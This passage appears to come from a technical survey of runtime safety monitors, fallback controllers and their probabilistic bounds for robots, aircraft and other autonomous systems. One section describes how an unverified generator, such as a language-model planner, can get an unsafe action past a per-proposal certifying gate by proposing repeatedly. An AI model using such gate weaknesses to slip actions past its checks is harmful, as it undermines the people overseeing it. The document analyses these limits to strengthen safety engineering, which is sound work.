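| Coordinate-based, while learning | 350 steps | 3.5% |
| Transition-wise | 2,100 steps | 21% |

Without any monitor, a robot exposed to this rate for 10,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of coming to harm, so even the slowest monitor helps. But the delay can easily add more risk than the proof allows. For the coordinate-based monitor to add no more than the corridor's η of 0.4 per cent, h would have to be below about 1 in 85,000.

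A value for h is hard to justify. The proof can't supply it, because h describes a world that has departed from the model. The value also has to hold in the most dangerous state the system may be in. In the corridor, that is the cell next to the stairwell, where the real wind creates a 45 per cent probability of a fall on the next move. With h = 0.45, the bound exceeds 1 after three moves.

### Why the distance from the model gives no useful bound

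We might try to avoid h by using only the size of the departure. Let d be the total variation distance between the real and the modelled probabilities of the next step. Over n steps, the probability of any event, including harm, then differs from its value under the model by at most nd, so small departures appear to add little to the probability of harm.

Small model errors also take a long time to detect. Suppose the model describes a fair coin, but the real coin lands heads 55 per cent of the time, so the distance d between them is 0.05. A gambler who knows this can increase the logarithm of their wealth by only 0.005 per toss on average, so reaching the alarm threshold for α = 5 per cent takes about 600 tosses. Multiplying the distance by the delay gives 0.05 × 600 = 30, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

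The problem is worse for smaller shifts. The growth rate for a nearly fair coin is about 2d², so the delay is about ln(1/α)/(2d²), and multiplying by d gives ln(1/α)/(2d). At α = 5 per cent, this product is below 1 only if d is above about 1.5, which is impossible because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Calculating the distance over the whole window, instead of adding it up step by step, does not solve the problem. Suppose the change is present from the start of the window, and the monitor raises an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ in the real world and at most α under the model. The two alarm probabilities then differ by at least 1 − α − γ, so the total variation distance over the window is at least that large. With α = 5 per cent and γ = 10 per cent, it is at least 85 per cent. If a monitor is good enough to detect the change, the real and modelled runs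 must therefore be very different, and a bound that treats every difference as possible harm must be close to useless.

### Using the barrier function to price the delay

A barrier function gives a better bound because it measures only differences that bring the system closer to harm. The bound B(x₀) + cT applies to functions that may rise by c per step on average. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) calls such a process a c-martingale, and *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) derives bounds for continuous time. The bound can be adapted here by taking c as the amount by which the real world violates the barrier inequality, while the monitor limits how long the violation can last.

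The derivation needs the following assumptions:

- The barrier function B(x) is never negative and is at least L in every unsafe state. (In the corridor, L is 1.)
- Before ν, the expected value of B does not rise. From ν until the handover, it rises by exactly mb per step, where m is the mean score and b is the fixed scale by which the monitor divides each change.
- The monitor observes the true state at every step, and every score lies between −1 and 1.
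- At ν, a betting strategy with capital ρ is available, and it stakes m/2 at every later step.

By n steps after the change, the average of B is at most B(x₀) + mbn. As in the original bound, dividing this by L, the lowest value B can have in an unsafe state, gives an upper limit on the probability of harm, B(x₀)/L + mbn/L.

B(x₀)/L is the proof risk η, so the rest is the cost of the delay. It does not matter how close to danger the system was at ν, because the average of B already accounts for that. If an alarm comes within N steps, the delay costs at most

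mb × min(T, N)/L.

The detection bound of Giacobbe and colleagues allows N = (8/m²) × ln(1/(αργ)). A large violation is harmful at each step but soon detected. A tiny one may last for the whole run but does little harm per step. The cost is highest in between, where N is equal to T and m = √(8 ln(1/(αργ))/T). Inserting this value shows that, whatever m is, the delay costs at most

b × √(8T ln(1/(αργ)))/L.

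Without a monitor, m could be as high as 1 for the whole run, and the bound would be bT/L. With the monitor, this term grows with the square root of T instead of in proportion to T. The full bound also includes γ, F and at most br/L for the reaction time.

For example, let b be one hundred-thousandth of L, and let the run last 10,000 steps. With α = 5 per cent, ρ = 1 per cent and γ = 0.1 per cent, the costs are:

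| Mean score m | N | Cost with the monitor | Cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.12% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1,290 | 0.39% | 3% |
| 0.108 | 10,000 | 1.08% | 1.08% |
| 0.03 | 129,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The worst case is thus a violation just too small for the monitor to detect before the run ends. Since the miss probability γ appears inside the logarithm, lowering it increases this violation's contribution only slightly. Raising γ from 0.1 to 10 per cent would reduce that contribution only from 1.08 to 0.89 per cent, but γ itself would add almost ten percentage points to the sum.

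The assumption that m is constant is the hardest to justify. If the mean score could vary between 0.1 and 1 during the run, we would have to use the lower value to calculate N and the higher one to calculate the harm, and the result would again be 10 per cent. The heater faults in Giacobbe and colleagues' experiments don't meet the assumption at all, because they violated the inequality at some temperatures and not at others.

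The bound also requires each step to change B very little compared with L. In the corridor, a slip next to the stairwell raises B from 1/3 to 1, so b has to be at least 2/3 to keep the score from exceeding 1. The calculated failure probability is then far above 100 per cent. The method suits systems that approach danger in many small steps, such as a large tank that fills slowly.

### Risks that add up over many decisions

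Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use the union bound for a related design. An unverified generator, such as a neural network or a language-model planner, proposes actions, and a gate lets through only those it has certified. If the gate rejects a proposal, the fallback takes over. The gate cannot observe the exact state, so it works with a set of states that are consistent with the readings. The probability of a safety violation within T steps is then at most

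Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the set. Each ε is the probability that, at its step, the gate certifies an action that is unsafe for some state in the set. η is the probability that the guarantee from the design stage fails, including the guarantee for the fallback. If the gate checks actions with a deterministic calculation, every ε can be zero, which leaves Γ + η. The original Simplex design is the special case in which the state is known exactly, so only η remains.

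This bound holds for any generator, even if an adversary replaces it during the run, provided that the generator cannot reach the motors without passing the gate. The bound also requires the gate to certify a whole set of actions at once. Wan and colleagues show that if the gate tests each proposal separately, the risk of admitting an unsafe action can grow with the number of proposals. Suppose each test has a 5 per cent chance of admitting an unsafe action, every proposal is unsafe, and the generator keeps proposing actions until one passes. If the tests are independent, the chance that an unsafe action gets through is 40 per cent after ten proposals and 92 per cent after fifty. If the tests are not independent, the chance after ten proposals can be as high as 50 per cent, or as low as 5 per cent if all the tests err together.

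If a state estimate has 13 coordinates, each with an independent 95 per cent interval, the chance that all 13 intervals contain the true values is 51 per cent.

The risk of a needless stop accumulates across missions and monitors. An anytime-valid test allows any number of checks within one run, but engineers who reset it before each of ten missions accept up to a 40 per cent chance of at least one needless stop. Ten different monitors on the same run could raise this to 50 per cent, so they must share α. The risk allowed by the proof accumulates too. At 1 in 243 per crossing, a robot that crosses the corridor 100 times could have a 34 per cent chance of falling, even if the model is perfect.

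Wan and colleagues' bound has no term for a wrong model of the system's motion. As a next step, they propose estimating the error in the models behind the design-stage guarantee. Until that is done, their bound covers a run only up to the change time, and a designer who wants to cover the rest has to add γ and the harm during the delay.

### Detected and undetected faults in safety standards

Engineers of ordinary safety equipment do similar calculations. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the ISO definition of the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms must detect and react to the fault within this interval. In a safety manual for one of its microcontrollers, Texas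 Instruments asks designers to schedule checks often enough for the chip to reach a safe state in time.

If a monitor's window N and the reaction time r fit into this interval, no harm can occur before the handover, so H is zero and the total risk is at most η + γ + F. This isn't possible in the corridor, because even at α = 5 per cent the ratio test can't raise an alarm within the five moves that a fall may take. Its miss probability for that interval is therefore 100 per cent.

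The interval can be hard to determine even for ordinary faults. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) finds that ISO 26262 gives very little guidance on identifying and dividing it. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins.

IEC 61508 also puts a number on undetected faults. As The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) explains, the average probability that a single device is out of order when needed is

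(undetected fault rate) × (half the test interval + repair time) + (detected fault rate) × (restoration time).

Detected faults are those that the device's own diagnostics find at once. The others remain until the next manual test, which is on average half a test interval away. The Association's example includes a pressure transmitter with eight detected and five undetected dangerous faults per ten million hours. If engineers test it once a year and every repair takes eight hours, undetected faults contribute 0.22 per cent to the probability of failure and detected ones 0.0006 per cent. The undetected faults are rarer but contribute over 300 times as much. This is the same calculation as harm rate times delay, with the time until someone notices the fault as the delay.

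Manual tests miss faults too, and the missed faults remain until someone restores the equipment to its original condition. In the Association's full example, a protection system with three transmitters and two valves fails on one demand in 717 if the tests are perfect. If the tests find only 85 to 98 per cent of the undetected faults, depending on the component, the system fails on one demand in 295.

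Engineers can estimate such percentages because they have lists of how components fail. The Association's figure of 85 per cent for valves comes from a table of five failure modes. The test does not check for one of them, internal leakage, which accounts for 15 per cent of failures. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways the world can depart from a model. Without one, a designer can calculate γ for a particular wind but not for departures in general. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning equipment. The LiDAR in the racing-car hallway was working normally when the cars hit the wall, so an analysis limited to malfunctions would have recorded no fault.

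## Systems that join proof, monitor and fallback

Engineers who cannot list every way a model may fail can record failures in trial runs and set the monitor's alarm so that it would have caught most of them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses this idea to derive a single bound on harm for a controller, its monitor and its fallback together.

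### A second plan that needs no camera

Sinha and colleagues' main example is a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. They trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In a demonstration where rain began 20 seconds into each run, the estimates became so poor that the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

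The proof assumes only that each estimate is within 1.3 metres and 7 degrees of the truth, and it contains no model of rain. An estimate outside these limits counts as a fault. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), so at every step it plans several seconds ahead but carries out only the first action before planning again. The edge of the runway is 6 metres from the centre line and the estimate can be off by 1.3 metres, so the controller has to keep the estimated position within 4.7 metres of the centre line. Wider error limits would force it to steer more cautiously, and narrower ones would cause more alarms.

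At each step the controller also makes a fallback plan, which may use only measurements that stay accurate when the camera fails, in this case the aircraft's speed. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, where some simple policy keeps the system safe without the camera. Here the set contains the states in which the aircraft is stopped on the runway. The plan must reach this set under every disturbance within a known bound and every estimation error within the limits. Both plans start with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft can carry out the rest of the fallback plan.

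A drone simulation shows why the controller has to prepare the fallback in advance. If the drone loses its vision, it can land safely, but not on the road it has to cross. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it slows down before the road and crosses only once it has a plan for landing on the far side. With a simpler controller, which looks for a landing plan only after the fault, the drone comes down on the road.

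Sinha and colleagues prove that the system never leaves its safe states if no fault occurs before the alarm. For the proof to apply, the alarm must come no later than the first faulty step, with no detection delay. A monitor that accumulates evidence over several steps could rarely do this, but one that judges single images may, because an image of heavy rain can look very different from one of a clear morning.

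### Setting the alarm from recorded faults

The monitor receives an anomaly score for each image. For the aircraft, a second neural network compresses and reconstructs the image, and the score is the reconstruction error, which tends to be high for unfamiliar images. A high score does not guarantee that the estimate is bad, so Sinha and colleagues choose the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which compares a new value with recorded ones and assumes only that they all come from the same source.

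The scores within a run depend on each other, which conformal prediction does not allow. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by recording only the score at the first fault in each run. If the runs are independent, so are these scores. One score per run is enough because the theorem requires only that the alarm come by the first fault.

Suppose the trial runs contain 33 faults and the designer accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is higher than at least three of the 33 recorded fault scores. When the score of a new fault from the same source is ranked with these 33, it is equally likely to take any of the 34 places. The monitor misses the fault if its score is among the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/34, or 8.8 per cent.

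In general, let δ be the risk setting of the monitor and n the number of recorded faults. Let d be the total variation distance between the trials and the real runs, measured at the first fault. The final theorem is

P(no harm before the time limit) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − d.

It relies on these assumptions:

- The equations of motion are correct, and disturbances stay within the known bound.
- The fallback's measurements are always accurate.
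- The recovery policy keeps the system in the recovery set.
- At the start, the controller can find a fallback plan and there is no alarm.
- The trial runs are independent and all come from one distribution.

In the sum η + γ + H + F, the first three assumptions make the proof risk η and the fallback's failure probability F zero. The prepared plan makes H, the harm during the delay, zero as well, so only the miss probability γ remains. The proof also assumes that a fault always occurs. If only a third of runs contained a fault, a 10 per cent miss probability would add at most 3.3 percentage points to the risk of a run.

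Sinha and colleagues offer an approximate controller for nonlinear motion, such as the aircraft's. It checks a random sample of disturbances and errors instead of all of them, so the bound also depends on how well the sample covers the worst cases.

### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues recorded 100 calibration runs in a photorealistic flight simulator, then tested the system on 900 new ones. Each run started in clear weather, with a one-in-three chance that visibility would begin to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds, for example because of darkness, rain, snow or motion blur. The loss of visibility ranged from slight to almost total.

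With the total risk set to 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. The share of missed faults stayed below its bound at every setting tested. An aircraft can stay on the runway after a missed fault if its position estimate is only slightly outside the limits or the alarm comes a little later, so the lack of runway departures does not mean that the bound is wrong or the monitor is perfect.

The theorem does not limit false alarms, but they were rare. Even at a total risk of 5 per cent, the aircraft almost never stopped in a run without a fault. At a total risk of 10 per cent, more than 80 per cent of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have left the runway. The remaining stops prevented no accident, although many may have followed real faults.

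*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a monitor for robots using scores from successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, but it doesn't bound missed failures, because that requires examples of failure.

### What the trial runs must have in common with the real ones

A designer who wants a lower risk needs to record more faults, not just more runs. With too few recorded faults, the monitor can meet the bound only by raising an alarm every time. A total risk of 5 per cent requires at least 20 recorded faults, and a risk of one in a thousand requires at least 1,000. If a third of runs contained a fault, recording 1,000 faults would take about 3,000 runs, and someone would have to know the aircraft's true position throughout each run.

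The faults in the trials must also occur in the same proportions as in operation. Suppose a fifth of real faults come from low sunlight, which the trials never included and which doesn't raise the anomaly score. The distance d is then 0.2, so the bound on missed faults rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The actual share of faults missed could be as high as 28 per cent. Further testing without low sunlight would not reveal this.

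Independence is just as hard to achieve. A hundred runs during one rainy afternoon share the same clouds and wet runway, so they contain much less information about rain than runs on a hundred different days. Sinha and colleagues suggest running new trials when an aircraft trained on American runways moves to Europe. But weather, lighting and equipment also change at a single airport, and d has no useful bound without further assumptions.

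To make d zero, Sinha and colleagues require that the mix of environments stay fixed and that the trials use the final controller with a perfect monitor, one that knows the true position. Their argument overlooks a small selection effect that arises when gradually developing rain triggers an alarm before the first fault. The faults reached without an alarm probably have lower scores than the faults in the trials.

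The bound on harm still holds, by the same splicing argument used for harm before the change time. Each real run is paired with a comparison run in which the controller ignores every alarm until the first fault. The comparison run follows the same distribution as the trials, and every fault missed in the real run would also be missed in the comparison run.

Even with identical conditions, the 10 per cent is an average over possible sets of trials. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) notes that the reliability after any one calibration follows a beta distribution. For 33 recorded faults and the threshold above, there is a 35 per cent chance that the monitor misses more than 10 per cent of faults, and a 3 per cent chance that it misses more than 20 per cent.

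### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The aircraft's monitor checks only the camera estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues split a proof's assumptions into parts and monitor each part. They start with a logical formula that specifies which combinations of parts are enough for the proof. If a vehicle needs both a suitable starting state and an accurate motion model, the formula is "A₁ and A₂". If it has two sensors and needs only one, the formula is "A₁ or A₂".

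Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that its assumption holds. A monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the assumption holds, so that a confidence of 0.8 is right in 80 per cent of cases. Raw monitors are rarely calibrated, so Ruchkin and colleagues adjust them by Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters to past confidences and outcomes. The fit can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

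A composition function then combines the confidences. If the assumptions are independent, confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "A₁ and A₂", and 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98 for "A₁ or A₂". Ruchkin and colleagues also try squaring the product to make it more cautious, and taking a weighted average. Two other functions, logistic regression and a Bayesian estimate, learn the combination from runs in which both monitors operated together.

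The bounds on these functions are fairly weak. Suppose each of two monitors reports a confidence that is always within 0.05 of the true probability, and the two confidences multiply to 0.55. Ruchkin and colleagues can then guarantee only a 25 per cent chance that both assumptions hold. This guarantee also requires the assumptions to be independent given the combined confidence, which may not be true if one storm can violate both.

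### A theorem about useful alarms

Ruchkin and colleagues' first theorem concerns runs in which the assumptions fail. Let e₁ be the largest possible share of safe runs among those that the model cannot produce. Let e₂ be the largest possible share among runs that the model can produce but that violate the proof's assumptions. The theorem states that

P(safe | the assumptions fail) ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Every run that violates the assumptions belongs to exactly one of these two groups. The overall share of safe runs is therefore a weighted average of the two groups' shares, so it cannot exceed the larger of e₁ and e₂. The sum in the theorem is a looser bound than necessary.

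The theorem gives an upper bound on safety, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound. A car that crashed in every run would satisfy the theorem with e₁ = e₂ = 0. Small values of e₁ and e₂ mean that the assumptions are relevant to safety, so an accurate alarm is rarely pointless, but they don't show that the alarm comes in time or that anything can prevent the failure.

Another theorem in the paper comes closer to a safety guarantee. If the combined confidence overestimates the true probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it also overestimates the probability of safety by at most e, because the proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold. A confidence of 0.9 with e = 0.05 therefore means at least an 85 per cent chance of safety. But the confidence can still fall to 0.1, and the framework includes no fallback for that case.

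### Two vehicles

The first case study is the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. Ruchkin and colleagues verified a neural controller on the gentler of two hills for a range of starting positions and sensor errors. They then simulated 2,002 runs with both hills. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor errors were in the verified range, and the other tested whether the last six observations fitted the model.

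The second is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. It has a one-in-three chance of a stuck fin, which limits how sharply it can turn. The vehicle made 194 runs in a detailed simulator.

When the assumptions failed, the mountain car was still safe in 18 per cent of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6 per cent, so most correct alarms would have preceded a real failure. The table shows how well the confidences predicted safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.50. Ruchkin and colleagues measured overconfidence by sorting the confidences into ten groups and finding the largest amount by which a group's average confidence exceeded its share of safe outcomes.

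| Confidence used | Mountain car: ranking | Mountain car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Second monitor only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Squared product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
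| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

Every combination ranked the cases better than either monitor did alone, but good ranking did not prevent overconfidence. The Bayesian estimate ranked the underwater cases best, yet it was the most overconfident for the mountain car.

Ruchkin and colleagues then repeated the calibration with a penalty four times as heavy for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this reduced the product's overconfidence from 0.18 to −0.08. For the mountain car, the product's overconfidence stayed at 0.18 because the second monitor became more cautious on average but less so when its confidence was above 90 per cent. They suggest using the confidence as an early warning, not as the final verdict on safety.

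### Calibrating the system that will actually run

Switching to a fallback changes which states a system visits, so data from the original controller may not describe the combined system. Tabbara and colleagues therefore calibrate twice. Their fallback is a learned policy without a safety proof, and a learned function predicts how safe the fallback would keep the system. They first use trial runs to estimate how much this function overestimates safety, and the system switches to the fallback when the corrected prediction is no longer positive. They acknowledge that the new switching rule may invalidate the first calibration, so they run the finished system from new starting states and calibrate again, this time on the smallest safety margin in each run.

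The second calibration needs no proof about the controller or fallback. For example, if all 999 trial runs are safe, the chance that the next run from the same distribution has a smaller safety margin than all of them is at most one in a thousand. But the guarantee covers only the system and conditions in those trials, so any change to the controller requires new trials.

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) reports the same problem in power grids. A learned controller can push the grid into a more stressed state, where an alarm score that used to indicate low risk now indicates higher risk. The paper likewise addresses this by calibrating on a fresh sample from actual operation.

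In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) keep the proof and measure how likely it is to apply to a new environment. They use recorded runs to find a range for the probability of each perception error, then calculate the lowest probability of safety within those ranges. They use runs from the new environment to calculate the probability that its true error rates lie within the same ranges. If that probability is 95 per cent and the lowest probability of safety is 99 per cent, the overall probability of safety is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or 94 per cent.

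This avoids assuming that the two environments are alike, but the 95 per cent figure depends partly on what the engineers believed before they saw the new data. Peper and colleagues make the comparison before deployment, so it would not detect rain that starts later. In tests on a simulated waypoint-following task and a mountain car with a camera, the comparison reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

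*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) allows for some change during operation by assuming the worst noise distribution in a set. Its controller switches to a backup policy, which may fail with a stated probability. The statistical confidence applies to each decision separately, so a guarantee for the whole run requires dividing the permitted risk among its decisions, which makes the controller more cautious.

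### Giving up the fixed distribution

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) makes no assumption about the distribution. Its monitor predicts how close a car will come to a collision and reports a range around the prediction. The monitor widens the next ranges after a wrong one and narrows them slightly after a correct one. In the long run, the share of wrong ranges approaches a chosen target whatever the environment does.

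The guarantee covers this average, not any particular moment. With a target of 5 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.01, each correct range raises the monitor's internal error level by 0.0005, and each wrong one lowers it by 0.0095. After 1,000 correct ranges, the level could rise from 0.05 to 0.55, and the monitor could then be wrong 58 times in a row before its range became wide enough to include every outcome. An emergency after a long quiet period might fall entirely within those 58 steps.

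Lin and colleagues also question alarms that respond only to unfamiliar inputs. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, they changed the pole's mass, which produced movements unfamiliar to the controller, but on average the controller still kept the pole upright. In such a system, an anomaly score like the one on Sinha and colleagues' aircraft could cause many needless stops.

### Correcting the estimate instead of stopping

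A fallback that stops the vehicle leaves its task unfinished. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) instead tries to repair the faulty estimate. It uses data to determine which true states could correspond to each perceived state, then uses those possible states to correct the controller's input. The theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always among them.

The car was safe in all 54 simulated driving scenarios with perfect perception, but in only 9 with a learned perception system. The correction kept the car safe in those 9 and made it safe in 33 of the other 45. In each of the remaining 12, the true state was at some point not among the possibilities, so the theorem did not apply.

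### What each system leaves unchecked

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) distinguishes abstract guarantees, which are about a model, from operational guarantees, which are about the physical system. The table compares how five of the systems get from an abstract guarantee to an operational one.

| System | Proof | Monitor | Calibration data | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
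| Sinha and colleagues | The fallback plan works if camera errors stay within limits until the alarm | Anomaly score of each image | 100 simulated runs with known positions | Motion model, disturbance bound, fallback sensors, and trials that match operation |
| Ruchkin and colleagues | The system is safe if the formula holds | Confidence in each assumption | Half of the 2,002 and 194 simulated runs | Stable calibration and limited dependence between assumptions; no fallback |
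| Tabbara and colleagues | Only a statistical bound for whole runs | Predicted safety of the fallback | Trial runs before and after the switching rule is final | Operation that matches the final trials |
| Peper and colleagues | Lowest probability of safety within a range of error rates | None during operation | Runs from the old and new environments | Motion model, prior beliefs, and no later change |
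| *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* | The car is safe if the true state is among the possibilities | Correction of each perceived state | Data linking perceived and true states | Possibilities that always include the true state |

The fallback can also share a weakness with the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a single sensing, modelling or timing failure can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. Sinha and colleagues reduce this danger with a fallback that doesn't use the camera, but their normal controller and fallback still share a motion model. If snow weakened the aircraft's brakes, that model would be wrong for both, so a prompt alarm would help no more than it did for the car on the icy road.

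The logic that switches control from one system to another can also fail. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), research on safety algorithms pays too little attention to these failures. A designer would have to add the probability of such a failure to the bound even if the monitor and fallback each worked perfectly.

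## Dangerous model errors that leave the observations unchanged

A monitor can detect a model error only if the error changes some reading. Some dangerous errors change no reading, or none until the accident, so no choice of features would let a monitor detect them before the accident. This makes them worse than the wind whose errors cancelled out in the averages, which a monitor with better features could detect.

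### A pin that wears unseen

Suppose the corridor robot parks after each delivery on a slope above the stairwell, where a steel pin holds its wheels. In the world model, each parking adds one unit of wear to the pin, which breaks at 10,000 units. Engineers replace the pin after 5,000 parkings, so the proof risk η is zero. But the supplier has switched to a softer alloy that wears by three units per parking, so the pin will break at the 3,334th parking.

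The robot's sensors measure its position and the rotation of its wheels, which depend on whether the pin holds, not on how much of it is left. For 3,333 parkings, every possible series of readings is equally probable with the soft pin and the modelled one. A monitor calculates its alarm from the readings, so the probability of an alarm during those parkings is also the same. If the false-alarm probability α is 1 per cent, at least 99 per cent of the robots with soft pins will roll into the stairwell without warning.

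Two worlds are observationally equivalent under a policy if they give the same probability to every series of observations while the system follows that policy. If one of them is the world model, any monitor misses the other with probability at least 1 − α, however long it runs. The two pins are equivalent only until the soft one breaks, but an alarm after that comes too late.

Equivalence is harmless if the two worlds differ only in, say, the colour of the pin. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) treats this as a question of identifiability, or whether two models that fit the same evidence can still disagree. It adds that the answer depends on which part of the model one needs and for what purpose. For a safety proof, the disagreements that matter are those about harm.

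### Where the differences hide

The pin's wear is a hidden state, a quantity that affects what happens later but isn't measured by the sensors. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm's safety controller had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with a colour camera and a thermal camera, but with only the colour camera it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

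Kim and colleagues estimated that a colour image gave 22 per cent of the information needed to tell whether the wax was too hot, and a thermal image gave 80 per cent. Ordinary accuracy would have made the colour camera look much better, largely because the wax was usually safe. A classifier using its images was right 87 per cent of the time, but scored only 63 per cent when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent on that second measure.

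Even perfect sensors give no evidence about actions that the system never tries. A shut-off valve that has stuck open produces the same readings as a working one until someone tries to close it. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for agents that plan with a learned world model. When such an agent does badly, its decision rule or its model may be at fault, and the model may be wrong only about actions the agent hasn't taken. The paper constructs a family of worlds in which the part of the loss due to each cause varies from none to all, but the observations are the same however many times the agent runs. If the loss is 0.4, any estimate of the part due to the decision rule has a worst-case average error of at least 0.2. Always guessing 0.2 achieves this bound.

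Trying an action occasionally may not be enough either. According to *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), a model learned from data with little variety in the actions can predict accurately under the usual policy but make much larger errors for other actions. This is a particular problem for a monitored system, because its fallback is often an action it has rarely or never taken. If a vehicle has never made an emergency stop, its own readings provide little evidence of how well it would make one, and any error may not be discovered until an alarm triggers the stop.

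Causal errors can remain even when the data contain many examples of every action. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives an abstract example, adapted here to braking. A human operator drives a robot over a floor that is dry half the time. The operator brakes hard when the floor is dry and gently when it is wet, but the robot's log doesn't include the state of the floor. In the log, every hard stop is short and every gentle stop is long.

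Two worlds would produce this log. In the first, hard braking causes the short stops. In the second, the dry floor causes them and the braking makes no difference. Suppose a new controller always brakes hard. All its stops are short in the first world, but half of them are long in the second. No amount of data from the human operator could have revealed this difference. A monitor running alongside the new controller would detect the first long stop, but that stop might end in the stairwell.

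Finally, harm may occur without anyone recording it. Suppose a cleaning robot uses a solvent whose vapour gives people in the next room headaches. The robot has no vapour sensor, and nobody connects the headaches with the robot. Even after the harm has happened, the observations are the same as if the solvent were harmless, so years without a reported incident are no evidence of safety. A monitor calibrated on recorded faults, like the one Sinha and colleagues built for their aircraft, would also miss these faults because they would never enter the record.

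### Unobservable modes and undiagnosable faults

In a linear system, the state changes by x → Ax at each step and the sensors read Cx, for fixed matrices A and C. Control engineers call a direction v an unobservable mode if Av = λv for some number λ and Cv = 0. Adding v to the starting state changes the state after t steps by λᵗv, but it changes the reading by λᵗCv, which is zero. If λ is greater than 1, the hidden difference grows with each step.

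For example, a boat might have a ballast tank on each side and a sensor that measures only the total amount of water. If one side is heavier, the boat leans and water flows towards that side. Here v = (1, −1), because one tank gains what the other loses. If the imbalance grows by 10 per cent a minute, one extra litre becomes 117 litres after 50 minutes, and the sensor's reading never changes.

A monitor doesn't always need to know the whole state. *Observability and diagnosability of finite state systems* (De Santis and Di Benedetto, 2016) distinguishes observability, the ability to reconstruct the state, from diagnosability, the ability to determine whether the system has been in certain critical states. Bollig credits Sampath and colleagues with introducing diagnosability in 1995 for systems that move between discrete states.

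Bollig proves exactly when a monitor can detect every fault within D steps without raising false alarms. It can do so unless two possible runs look the same to the monitor, one with a fault at least D steps ago and the other with no fault so far. The monitor would have to raise an alarm in both runs or in neither, so it would be wrong in one of them. The monitor does not need to observe the fault directly. In one of Bollig's examples, it can detect the fault because a regular signal is missing for a single step when the fault occurs.

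A program can search a finite model for such pairs of runs in polynomial time, so engineers can find some blind spots before they build the monitor. However, *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems* (Hu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, which makes the search impractical for systems with many components. The search also covers only faults that the engineers have put in the model, so it would find the problem with the soft pin only if someone had thought to include soft pins.

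Diagnosability alone isn't enough for safety, because a fault may become visible only through the harm it causes. The soft pin is diagnosable, since the robot's roll down the slope reveals it. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* builds on safe diagnosability, a stricter condition that Paoli and Lafortune proposed in 2003. It requires the monitor to detect the fault within a bounded delay and before the system violates its safety specification. The soft pin does not meet this condition. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune regard safe diagnosability as a necessary step towards a controller that can respond to faults.

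### A limit on every gate

Real sensors often give only weak evidence about a hidden state. For example, a worn pin might rattle slightly. For such cases, Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any gate that uses observations to decide which actions to allow.

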